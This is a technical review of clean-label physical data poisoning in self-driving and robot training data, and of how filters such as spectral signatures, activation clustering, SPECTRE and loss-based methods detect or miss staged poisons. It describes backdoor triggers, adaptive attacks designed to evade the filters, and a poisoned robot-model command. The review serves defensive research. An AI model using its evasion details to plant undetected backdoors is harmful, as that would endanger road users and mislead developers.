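# Filtering and Detecting Clean-Label Physical Poisons in Robot and Driving Data

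## What a clean-label physical poison is and how it enters driving and robot data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker supplies or arranges some of the training examples, called poisons, so that the model does something its developer did not intend. Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can edit the dataset by changing image files, labels or both. But self-driving cars and robots are trained on recordings of real places and objects, so an attacker can also poison the data without editing the dataset, by rearranging something that a car or robot will record.

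A physical poison is a recording of a staged scene. It is usually clean-label, meaning that its label is the one a careful annotator would give. The developer's own sensors record the scene, and the developer's own staff or software label it correctly. One defence is to filter the data by deleting examples that seem to be poisons before training. However, driving and robot data contain many strange but genuine examples. Filtering may also remove these, and a model that never sees them will probably handle them badly.

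### From the sensor to the released model

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent held by Tesla, describes the steps that determine whether a clip from a car's cameras, such as one showing a tyre lying in its lane, is used for training. The car already runs a neural network for driving. A second, much smaller classifier takes that network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as input and scores how likely the scene is to contain whatever the developer currently wants more of, such as tyres on the road, tunnel exits or bicycles on the back of a car. A hundred or a thousand examples may be enough to train this classifier, and the developer can send a new one to the fleet over the air.

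If the score passes a threshold, the car uploads the sensor data along with details such as its location, speed and steering angle. Other conditions can apply, such as a limit of one clip every 30 minutes. Reviewers annotate the clip, it joins the training set, and the retrained network is sent to the cars as an update. Karpathy calls the small classifier a "trigger classifier" because it triggers uploads, which is unrelated to the triggers in poisoning research.

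A patent describes a design, which may differ from the system on the road. But *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) also describes Tesla's collection as event-triggered, with automatic annotation. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) adds that, before release, the retrained network goes through unit tests and then a period in "shadow mode", in which it runs in cars without controlling them.

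Software does much of the labelling. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes models that mark objects, lanes and signs offline, an automated check for annotation errors, and human experts who verify complex scenes. No one watches all the data from Tesla's supervised driving, which the paper puts at more than 9 billion miles by early 2026.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a training loop in which a model called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs of driverless trips. Waymo then generates a better behaviour for the same event, trains on it, tests the result in simulation and releases it after a safety review.

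Robot data arrive by more routes. An operator can steer a robot by remote control while the system logs camera images and the robot's movements. Video of people doing the task is cheaper. The Huxiu article *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes how Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, pays members of the public to film themselves cooking and tidying. By October 2026 they had uploaded 37.5 million clips through an app that had reached 112 countries. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours of video in two years from up to 600,000 people. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports on a similar platform from the startup Memories.ai, whose customers include three frontier AI labs.

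Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone has poisoned the data. However, people who film at home choose what is on the table in front of the camera. Buyers reject invalid video, but a valid video can still contain an object that someone put there to poison the data.

Researchers and hobbyists also share robot data openly. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) poisoned the training data of smolVLA, an open model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A few poisoned samples were enough to plant a command that disables the robot. Their trigger was a word rather than a staged scene, but the trust in community contributions that they criticise would let a staged scene into the data just as easily.

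### What the attacker wants

Some attackers only want to lower a model's overall accuracy and don't much care which cases it gets wrong. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the conventional aim of poisoning and compares it to a denial of service.

A backdoor is a link that an attacker plants in a model between a trigger and a wrong output. The model behaves normally unless the trigger is present. The trigger can be an object, pattern or state, such as a sticker on a sign or a particular manoeuvre by the car ahead.

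Correctly labelled examples can teach a network to give a wrong output because networks learn correlations. If many training photographs of one person show sunglasses, a face-recognition network may learn to associate sunglasses with that person and then misidentify a stranger who puts on a pair, even though every label in the training set is correct.

Developers normally judge a model on test examples held back from training. As Gao and colleagues stress, these tests can show a general loss of accuracy but not a backdoor, because ordinary test examples lack the trigger. Staged scenes can also mislead developers by raising the model's test score. If some recordings of the staged corner end up among the test examples, they show the trigger together with the true label, so a model that has learned to rely on the trigger gets them right.

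### Wrong labels, altered files and staged scenes

The crudest poison carries a false label. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, describe a well-known backdoor that made a road-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carried a yellow square. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker must be able to write to the dataset or control the labelling. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) list publishers of public datasets, users of self-driving cars and employees of outside training services among the people who could supply poisoned driving data. The obvious weakness of a wrong-label poison is that anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong.

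An attacker can get past that inspection by keeping the true label and altering the image slightly. A common method adds faint noise, computed so that the network's activations for the altered image resemble those for images that contain the trigger. The attacker must be able to change files after the camera has made them, and usually needs some knowledge of the victim's model. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows its architecture. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), attacks that leave the labels alone generally need more poisons than wrong-label attacks and succeed less often.

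An attacker who stages a scene needs neither kind of access, only a spot that the fleet drives past or an account on a platform that buys video. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) assumed no more than this in *Bait and Switch*, where they put billboards beside simulated traffic lights and had an honest human label the data. A clip of a tyre placed in the lane on purpose looks the same, and gets the same label, as a clip of one that fell off a lorry.

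In exchange, the attacker loses a good deal of control. Light and viewpoint vary, the developer decides which clips to keep, and the attacker cannot tune a real tyre pixel by pixel against a neural network.

The usual terms blur these distinctions. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats "clean-label" as another name for attacks that modify the input, which leaves no category for staged scenes. "Physical" often describes only the trigger. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues set off a backdoor in a car's cruise control by speeding up and slowing down in front of the car. But they planted that backdoor by altering logged measurements, which on a real fleet would require a compromised data logger or a corrupted data supplier.

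Dao and colleagues call their method a clean-label physical attack, and its poisons are photographs with computed noise added. They wanted a face-recognition network to mistake person A for person B whenever A wore sunglasses. As a baseline much closer to a staged scene, they also tried adding unaltered photographs of B in sunglasses, labelled as B. They tested five pairs of people, with poisons making up 5% or 10% of B's photographs. The unaltered photographs never worked in four pairs. In the fifth, the network mistook A for B 35% of the time at the lower dose and 82% at the higher. With the strongest noise, the attack succeeded 85% to 100% of the time in every pair.

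So results of this kind carry over only partly to staged scenes. The high success rates probably overstate what an attacker could do with real objects alone. The results could either overstate or understate how well filters would work on staged scenes. Computed noise moves an image's activations away from those of its own class, and a filter that detects this shift may find no such shift in a plain photograph. But noise optimised against a network may also evade a filter that would detect a cruder, unoptimised object.

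### When is a label correct?

For a classifier, a label is clean if it correctly names what the picture shows, such as "stop sign" for a picture of a stop sign. In object detection, the label is a set of boxes, each with a class. It is clean if the boxes fit the real objects, have the right classes and leave no object out. The staged tyre is correctly labelled, with a tight box marked as debris.

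Demonstrations are harder. A robot that learns by imitation receives camera images paired with the movements that the demonstrator made, and those movements are the label. "Clean-label" then means only that the recorded movement really took place. An operator who fumbles a grasp on purpose produces an accurate record of a bad action, and an annotator who compares the record with the video will find that they agree. (Where the data are videos of human hands, software has to estimate part of the action, since, as 易 points out, film does not capture force or touch well. Those labels can be wrong without any attacker.)

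An attacker who provides demonstrations controls both the scene and the label. Someone who stages a scene for passing cars usually controls only the scene. In a loop like Waymo's, where the company generates the behaviour that the model copies, the attacker has even less control over what the model learns to do.

### Why routine checks find nothing wrong

Developers already check their data, mainly for mistakes and damage. The automated check that Abbaspour and colleagues describe uses general-purpose vision models to find annotation errors. It should pass the staged tyre's label, because the label is correct. File-integrity checks compare a file with a fingerprint taken at capture, or look for missing and inconsistent values. They don't catch the tyre either, because the file hasn't changed since capture and nothing is missing. Comparing sensors doesn't help, because the tyre is really there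 and the camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) all detect it.

The clip might stand out because it is unusual. But the upload rules are designed to select unusual clips, so many of the other clips the developer collects are unusual too.

The evidence about staged scenes so far comes from experiments. A search of the web and news coverage found no documented case of anyone staging real scenes to poison a vehicle or robot fleet outside a laboratory, though incident databases may hold one. This absence is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because an attack that leaves labels correct and files intact gives a developer little to notice or report.

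### How to score a filter

Two things matter about any filter: whether it removes the poisons, and what else it removes. The elimination rate is the share of poisons that it deletes, and the sacrifice rate is the share of clean examples that it deletes by mistake:

$$\text{elimination rate} = \frac{\text{poisons removed}}{\text{all poisons}}, \qquad \text{sacrifice rate} = \frac{\text{clean examples removed}}{\text{all clean examples}}$$

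*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard statistical names for these quantities, true positive rate and false positive rate.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisons, and it is hard to interpret unless the denominator is given. Abbasi and colleagues divide by the whole training set, while Dao and colleagues divide by the examples of one class. The difference can be large. In *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), the same poisons made up 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set.

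The attack success rate is the share of triggered test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. It should be compared with a baseline, because a clean model can make the same mistake. Dao and colleagues' attack with genuine photographs worked for only one pair of faces, and the network already confused those two people 26% of the time before any photographs of sunglasses were added. They suspect that B's ordinary eyeglasses caused the confusion.

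In an invented example, a developer has a million clips, of which 2,000 show overturned lorries, and 100 of those 2,000 are staged. The poisoning rate is 0.01% of the whole set and 5% of the lorry clips. A filter with an elimination rate of 95% and a sacrifice rate of 1% deletes 95 poisons and 9,999 clean clips, so fewer than one in a hundred of the deleted clips is a poison. The five remaining poisons may or may not be enough to preserve the backdoor, and the only way to find out is to retrain the model and measure the attack success rate again. Because the sacrifice rate is an average over all the clean data, it would still be 1% even if the deleted clips included all 1,900 genuine recordings of overturned lorries.

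## Spectral signatures and activation clustering: how they work and where they fail

A developer cannot find a staged scene by checking labels or files. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two filters published in 2018, instead use the internal activations of a network that has trained on the suspect data. The activations the network produces for an example, usually taken from a late layer, form a vector called the example's representation. Two photographs of overturned lorries may differ in almost every pixel and still have similar representations, because the network has learned to treat them alike.

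Both filters rely on the assumption that the poisoned and clean examples in a class have representations that form separate groups. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this latent separability in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. One reason to expect it is that a backdoored network recognises poisons by their trigger and clean examples by their ordinary features.

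### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poisons.
2. Collect the representations of all examples that share a label.
3. Subtract the class's average representation from each of them.
4. Find the direction along which the results vary most. In linear algebra this is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centred representation per row.
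5. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples from every class and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

If $R(x_i)$ is the representation of example $x_i$, $\bar{R}$ is the class average and $v$ is the top singular vector, the score is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer has to guess the maximum number of poisons. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times that number of examples from each class, since they don't know which class the attacker chose. Even if the ranking is perfect, at least a third of the examples they remove from the poisoned class are clean, as are all the examples they remove from the other classes.

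"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The poisons were images from another class with a small mark added and the wrong label, such as aeroplanes labelled as birds. With 250 or 500 poisons in the target class, the filter usually left fewer than ten, although in the worst run it left 57 of 250. Retraining then brought the attack success rate to within two percentage points of the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake. The same procedure failed on raw pixels, so the method needs a network that has amplified the trigger.

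Wrong labels are a large part of why the network amplifies the trigger. A network that labels an aeroplane as a bird because of one pixel has to let that pixel outweigh the wings and the fuselage. A staged clip of an overturned lorry has the right label, and the network can predict that label from the lorry alone. It may still learn the trigger, but training puts less pressure on it to represent the trigger strongly.

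Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method works. Suppose that poisons make up a fraction $e$ of a class, with $e$ below one half, and that neither the poisons nor the clean examples have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If $d$ is the distance between the averages of the two groups, the top direction separates them whenever

$$d^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{e}$$

"Separates" means that a cut-off on the distance from the class average, measured along that direction, puts fewer than a fraction $e$ of each group on the wrong side. With $\sigma = 1$, the condition requires a distance of about 7.7 when poisons are 10% of the class and about 24.5 when they are 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter can succeed at shorter distances, although smaller groups are in fact harder to find.

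### Why a small group disappears

If a fraction $e$ of a class sits at distance $d$ from the rest, it adds $e(1-e)d^2$ to the variance along the line between the two groups. With $d = 3$, the added variance is 0.81 when the fraction is 10% of the class, but only about 0.09 when it is 1%.

Suppose the representations of lorry clips vary in just two independent directions. One reflects the time of day and has a variance of 1.5. The other reflects whatever distinguishes the staged clips. Along it, the means of the two groups differ by the shift of 3, and the variance within each group is 1.

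If 10% of the clips are staged, the variance in the second direction rises to 1.81. This exceeds 1.5, so the filter scores clips along that direction. The staged clips score 8.3 on average and the others 1.1. If 1% are staged, the variance rises only to 1.09, so the filter scores clips by time of day instead. It deletes clips from noon and midnight, while the staged clips score no higher than the rest.

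This arithmetic is the same whatever makes the group different. If the shifted 10% were genuine clips of lorries that overturned in snow, they would still add 0.81 to the variance and get an average score of 8.3, so the filter would delete them.

Tran and colleagues tested whether natural variety within a class would hide the poisons. They merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets" and added car images with a trigger and the label "pets". The filter removed every poison, so two large natural groups in a class do not necessarily hide mislabelled cars. But the class had no small group of genuine images, so the experiment did not test whether the filter would delete such a group by mistake.

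### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also start by training a network on the suspect data. They take the activations of its last hidden layer, group them by label, and compress each example's activations to ten numbers, because distances become less informative in thousands of dimensions. They then split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns every example to the nearer one.

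K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the developer must decide whether one of them is poison, most simply by comparing their sizes. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the smaller cluster in a poisoned class contained almost exactly the poisoned examples, while clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30. A developer who believes an attacker could supply at most a fifth of a class can treat any cluster below that size as suspicious.

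The silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are by comparing an example's average distance to points in its own cluster with its average distance to points in the other cluster. The score is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its average score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

They preferred a slower test, in which the developer retrains the network without the suspicious cluster and then uses the new network to classify that cluster. If the new network mostly gives the examples their existing label, the cluster passes. If it mostly puts them in another class, they are probably mislabelled poisons from that class.

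On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly. It made no mistakes on traffic signs from driving video, where stop signs with a sticky note were labeled "speed limit" and poisons made up 15% or 33% of the class. Chen and colleagues couldn't plant this backdoor with 10% or less, so the sign experiment doesn't show whether clustering can detect smaller shares of poison.

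The silhouette score was less dependable. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. The warning sign class, which mixed pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, traffic lights and other signs, scored 0.09 both with and without poisons.

A staged scene should pass the reclassification test. A network that has never seen the staged lorries can still recognise an overturned lorry, so it will classify them as lorries and the test will clear the cluster. Chen and colleagues' explanation for why their method works also implies that it would work less well on staged scenes. They suggest that a mislabelled stop sign still resembles other stop signs, which the network must learn to distinguish from speed limit signs, but that it has no need to learn differences within a class. Staged lorries differ from other lorries only within their class, so the network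 may not separate them.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) offers a closer comparison. It examines networks that respond to certain patterns as if they had a backdoor, although nobody poisoned them. Like a network trained on staged scenes, they learned this response from normal training data. Silhouette scores for sets of clean images overlapped with scores for sets that also contained the patterns, and many of the clean sets scored higher. Subtle triggers also make detection harder. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisons and clean images separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

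### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong et al., 2021) shows that spectral signatures fail as the number of poisons falls. The poisons were mislabeled images with a one-pixel trigger, in a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 clean images. With 500 poisons, filtering cut the attack success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, it cut the rate only from 89% to 88%. With 125, the rate rose from 63% to 83% because the filter removed clean images and left poisons behind.

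Tran and colleagues had removed most poisons at a dose of 250, so the dose at which the method fails evidently depends on the trigger and the training run. *PiDAn* (2022) also reports weak results for spectral signatures. Removing the top 15% of images caught fewer than half of the poisons in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and fewer than 30% in a German traffic-sign dataset.

SPECTRE is a repair for the problem in the lorry example, where ordinary variation hides a small group. It first estimates the average $\hat\mu$ and the covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean examples (the covariance describes how widely they spread in each direction). The poisons would distort an ordinary estimate, so SPECTRE uses a robust one, which limits the influence of a small number of unusual points. It then rescales, or "whitens", every representation $h$:

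$$\tilde{h} = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \hat\mu)$$

After this step, the clean examples have a variance of about 1 in every direction. Time of day no longer dominates the variation among the lorry clips, and with enough clips to measure the difference, even the 1% that were staged would determine the top direction. SPECTRE's final score combines an example's position along the top directions with its overall distance from the centre, because varied poisons may not line up along a single direction.

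In Hayase and colleagues' test with 125 poisons, SPECTRE removed 124. It removed 51 when an ordinary covariance estimate replaced its robust one.

However, the method requires the developer to estimate the share of poisons. Its theoretical guarantee also assumes that the clean data follow a Gaussian distribution, and it needs a number of examples that grows with (d/ε)², where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the share of poisons. For 4,096 dimensions and a 5% share, that is on the order of billions of examples, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep at most about a hundred directions, and they choose the number by trying each option and comparing the resulting scores.

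The SPECTRE paper warns that keeping too many directions can include some in which the clean data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, and that these directions distort the estimate. A driving dataset is likely to have heavy tails because its upload rules favour unusual clips. Whitening can also make a genuine rare group more conspicuous. If the class otherwise varies little in the direction that distinguishes lorries in snow, rescaling pushes those clips outwards just as it would push staged ones. SPECTRE identifies the attacked class by choosing the one with the highest average score, so it will select a class even when the dataset is clean.

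### Tests on clean-label poisons

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) showed early on that a backdoor can work even if its trigger never appears in the training data. The attack added the kind of faint computed noise described earlier to correctly labelled photographs. The poisoned networks recognised only 44% of images that carried the trigger, compared with 99% for clean networks.

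Saha and colleagues then tried spectral signatures on ten pairs of ImageNet classes. In each pair, the attacked class contained 800 clean photographs and 100 poisons. They ran the filter only on the attacked class, and it flagged 135 images per pair. In eight pairs, none of the flagged images were poisons. In the other two, the filter caught 55 and 8 of the 100 poisons.

Deleting 135 images at random would have caught 15 poisons on average, so in most pairs the filter did worse than chance. The poisons in those pairs had unusually low scores, probably because the class varied most in some ordinary respect and the poisons fell near the middle of that range. Training also had little chance to amplify the trigger, because Saha and colleagues froze a pretrained network and retrained only its last layer.

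*Checkerboard* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer clean-label attack that adds a faint pattern. Spectral signatures caught none of its poisons but deleted 15% of the clean images in CIFAR-10 and 19% in a version of ImageNet.

Clean-label poisons can be detectable even when spectral signatures and activation clustering miss most of them. Hayase and colleagues tested an attack that makes each image hard to recognise and then adds a visible mark in the corners, so the network learns to rely on the mark. They compared three ways of degrading the images, with 125 poisons each time. Spectral signatures caught 1, 0 and 28 of the poisons, activation clustering caught 17, 24 and 20, and SPECTRE caught all 125 each time.

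That success may not carry over to staged scenes. An attacker who leaves the lorry intact does not push the network to rely on the trigger, so the trigger's trace and the backdoor are probably both weaker.

### Attacks designed to evade the filters

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, a 2023 paper on the assumptions behind such defences, points out that an attacker who knows a filter depends on latent separability can design an attack that violates that assumption. Qi and colleagues designed two such "adaptive" attacks and compared them on CIFAR-10 with six existing attacks, using 150 poisons (0.3% of the training set) in each. The table shows both adaptive attacks and four of the existing ones. Each cell under a filter gives the elimination rate, then the attack success rate after retraining.

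| Attack | Success with no filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, wrong label | 99.9% | 98.0% / 1.3% | 100% / 1.1% | 100% / 0.8% |
| Trigger that differs for each image, wrong label | 95.3% | 63.5% / 1.1% | 0% / 95.3% | 100% / 1.0% |
| Trigger that works on one class only, wrong label | 96.5% | 62.9% / 96.4% | 33.1% / 65.2% | 100% / 1.7% |
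| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% / 40.8% | 33.3% / 62.2% | 100% / 1.6% |
| Adaptive, blended trigger | 76.5% | 13.3% / 62.0% | 0% / 76.0% | 6.9% / 69.0% |
| Adaptive, patch trigger | 97.5% | 10.0% / 93.1% | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 94.8% |

SPECTRE stopped every attack except the two designed to evade such filters. In those two attacks, some images with the trigger keep their true labels, so the network cannot classify by the trigger alone and has to use the rest of the image too. The trigger is also fainter during training and varies from one poison to the next, which scatters the poisons' representations.

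A staged scene might meet similar conditions without any effort from the attacker, because a tyre also appears in genuine clips where it has no special meaning, and its appearance varies with real light and viewpoint. The comparison is imperfect because the adaptive attacks also used wrong labels. Those attacks also became easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisons to 1,000.

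The elimination rate is also a poor predictor of whether an attack still works after filtering. Spectral signatures removed about 63% of the poisons in both the second and third rows of the table, but this disabled one backdoor and left the other almost unaffected. In the clean-label row, they removed 94.4%, leaving about eight poisons, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on average.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) found the same weak relationship in networks that summarize computer code (*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*). In two thirds of their scenarios, other settings for spectral signatures worked better than the usual ones. In one scenario, the attack succeeded every time after filtering with the usual settings and 4% of the time after filtering with better ones. No setting was best in every scenario, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger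 can't choose between settings by measuring the attack success rate.

Filtering can lower accuracy even when there are no poisons. Qi and colleagues' version of spectral signatures deleted 15% of a clean CIFAR-10 training set, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. SPECTRE deleted 1.5%, and activation clustering deleted nothing.

### Combining the two filters

Combining spectral signatures and activation clustering could help if they make different mistakes. Tamang (2026) tested this in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* with a score that averages an example's spectral rank within its class and a yes-or-no flag from clustering. The clustering step ignores any cluster that makes up more than 35% of its class, to avoid flagging every clean class. The poisons were images with a white square and a wrong label.

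Tamang reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores higher than a randomly chosen clean example, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On small chest X-rays, the combined score reached at least 0.996 at every dose. On CIFAR-10, it reached 0.968 when poisons were 1% of the whole training set and 0.963 when they were 5%. At 10%, the backdoor worked 97% of the time, but spectral signatures fell to 0.545 and clustering flagged no images, so the combined score was also 0.545.

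That 10% is a share of the whole training set. All the poisons went into one class that had started with a tenth of the data, so at the 10% rate they made up half of that class. That made it unlikely that either cluster would fall below the 35% limit, which would explain why clustering flagged nothing.

Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral filter fails, but the scoring formula suggests a reason. The filter scores each example by its squared distance from the class average. If a fraction $e$ of the class is poisoned and the poisons lie a distance $d$ from the clean examples, the poisons are $(1-e)d$ from the average and the clean examples are $ed$ from it on the other side. When $e$ is one half, these distances are equal, and squaring removes the difference in sign, so both groups get the same scores however far apart they are. Tran and colleagues' condition, which requires $e$ to be below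 one half, also stops applying at this point.

Staged examples are unlikely to make up half of any class in data from a vehicle fleet, but they could come much closer to that share in a robot task with a few hundred demonstrations from a handful of contributors.

Tamang's runs on clean data are more relevant to fleets. In two of five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, and in the other three it flagged none. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer may lose 3% of a clean dataset by chance.

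### Scenes with many objects

All the image experiments described above give each picture a single label. Chen and colleagues took their traffic signs from driving video, but they cropped each sign out of its frame before training. A detector for a self-driving car works on the full frame, which might contain a lorry, six cars and a traffic light, so the frame as a whole has no single class.

A developer could compute one representation for each labelled box and compare those of all the lorry boxes. This is close to Chen and colleagues' set-up, but it may miss a trigger outside the box, such as the billboards that Patel and colleagues placed beside traffic lights. One representation for the whole frame would include the billboard, but also everything else in the street, so a small object might barely shift it.

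The developer also has to decide what counts as one example. A ten-second clip can supply hundreds of nearly identical frames, so a single event, staged or genuine, may form a tight cluster of its own. Counting clips instead of frames avoids this. The developer must also decide how much to delete. If they remove only the suspicious lorry's box, the lorry stays in the picture without a label, and the detector learns to treat it as background. Removing the whole clip also removes the correctly labelled cars and traffic light.

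### Continuous actions

Both filters compare samples within a class, but a model that outputs a steering angle or the movement of a robot arm has no classes. *Stop-and-Go* (2020), a study of backdoors in a controller that sets a vehicle's acceleration to reduce congestion, created two classes by separating samples in which the vehicle sped up from those in which it slowed down. Neither filter could then distinguish 800 samples with the trigger from 80,000 genuine ones. The silhouette score was 0.74 for the genuine data and 0.75 for the poisoned data, so both sets would count as poisoned under Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.10 to 0.15.

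High scores on genuine data are unsurprising. Drivers brake for red lights, pedestrians and queues, so a group defined by braking may well contain several distinct clusters. Narrower groups, such as hard braking at low speed, would be more uniform, but each would have fewer examples for estimating what is normal.

Another option is to ignore groups and rank the whole dataset together. Le and colleagues do this and remove a fixed 10% or 15% of examples, regardless of label. But a small set of poisons makes up a much smaller fraction of the whole dataset than of its group. In the earlier example of a million clips, the 100 staged clips, at a distance of 3, would add 0.43 to the variance of the lorry class but 0.0009 to the variance of the whole set.

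Grouping by source could have the opposite effect. One robot operator's staged demonstrations may be a tiny part of the full dataset but a large part of what that operator submitted. For a fleet, the natural grouping would be by location, since many cars may record the same staged corner. But an unusual, genuine junction would stand out too.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, do not use groups. They studied agents trained by trial and error, with triggers designed to blend into the normal environment. The agents' activations still differed when a trigger was present, and a small classifier trained only on clean samples could detect the difference while the agent was running. This method blocks the harmful action but does not change the training data. It needs samples the developer knows are clean, and if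 those samples contain no overturned lorries, the first genuine one may look abnormal too.

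## Loss-based and influence-based filters: how they work and what they mistake for poison

Spectral signatures and activation clustering examine what a trained network computes for each example. A developer can also examine how each example affects training. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the label. A loss-based filter removes examples with unusual loss. An influence-based filter estimates how the finished model would differ if it had been trained without a given example. Neither filter needs the data to have classes, so both also apply to steering angles and arm movements.

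### Two opposite rules

A loss-based filter removes examples whose loss stays high, on the assumption that an example that contradicts the rest of the data will be hard to fit. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a simple version that trains a model on all the data, then deletes the examples the model fits worst, such as the worst 5% of each class.

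The other rule flags examples whose loss falls unusually fast. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set with each of nine attacks in turn. Every time, the average loss fell faster on the poisons than on the clean images. In six of the nine attacks, the average loss on the poisons was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). The researchers say this happens because a trigger is a simple pattern that always comes with the same label, so a network learns it sooner than it learns what a bird looks like.

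Li and colleagues found that it isn't enough to delete the low-loss examples early in training. Some poisons still have a high loss at that point, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons. If the developer waits longer, the loss on many clean images becomes low too. Anti-backdoor learning therefore changes the training so that clean images can't catch up. For an example with loss $\ell$, the network minimises

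$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold, set to 0.5 in the experiments. Above the threshold, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it, training pushes the loss back up. Clean images hover around the threshold, while the loss on poisons drops so quickly that it gets past. After 20 of 100 epochs, the developer isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. The remaining epochs raise the loss on those examples and lower it on all the others, so that the network unlearns the trigger.

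Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this method cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, and accuracy on clean images rose by about a percentage point. The two attacks that Li and colleagues class as clean-label succeeded 0.1% of the time or less. On a dataset without poisons, the method lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Deletion also worked against a simple patch trigger. When Li and colleagues removed the 20% of images with the lowest loss and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 11%. But poisons made up only 10% of the data, so at least half of the deleted images were clean.

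The method was weaker against a trigger blended into the whole image, which still worked 16% to 25% of the time on three datasets. Li and colleagues suspect that such triggers are harder to isolate because clean images can contain similar patterns. A real object in a staged scene would be harder to isolate for the same reason. The poisoning rate also matters. These poisons made up 10% of the training set, while the 100 staged lorry clips in the earlier example made up 0.01% of their dataset.

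### Where a staged scene would fall

If an annotator labels an overturned lorry as a building, the loss on that clip will probably stay high until the network memorises it, so the high-loss rule will delete the clip and the low-loss rule will keep it.

A genuine clip of a lorry that overturned in snow may be treated the same way. Its label is right, but few other clips resemble it, so the network is slow to fit it and the high-loss rule can't distinguish it from the label error. The low-loss rule would usually keep the clip, unless it contained so many near-identical frames that its loss fell as fast as a poison's.

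The loss on a staged clip depends largely on how many similar clips the dataset contains. A few would be hard to learn, like the lorry in snow. A hundred recordings of the same staged corner could be easy to learn, and the low-loss rule might isolate them. At some number in between, their loss would fall at an ordinary rate and neither rule would work. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, found the same dependence in an attack that blends random noise into images. The poisons were harder to learn than ordinary images at a low poisoning rate and easier at a high enough rate.

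The two rules also mistake different clean clips for poison. The high-loss rule mostly flags rare real cases by mistake. The low-loss rule is likely to flag the most ordinary clips, such as an empty motorway in daylight, and a developer with thousands of these can delete some without much harm. However, anti-backdoor learning trains the network to get the examples it isolates wrong, rather than just deleting them, and Li and colleagues found that accuracy suffers when the isolated share is large.

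### Loss trajectories

BaDLoss, the filter that Alex and colleagues propose, flags examples whose loss follows an unusual path, whether it falls too fast or too slowly. The developer starts with 250 training examples known to be clean, called probes. They train a network for 30 epochs and record the loss on every example after each epoch. If $\ell_t(i)$ is the loss on example $i$ after epoch $t$, the example's trajectory is the vector

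$$s_i = \big(\ell_1(i), \ell_2(i), \ldots, \ell_{30}(i)\big)$$

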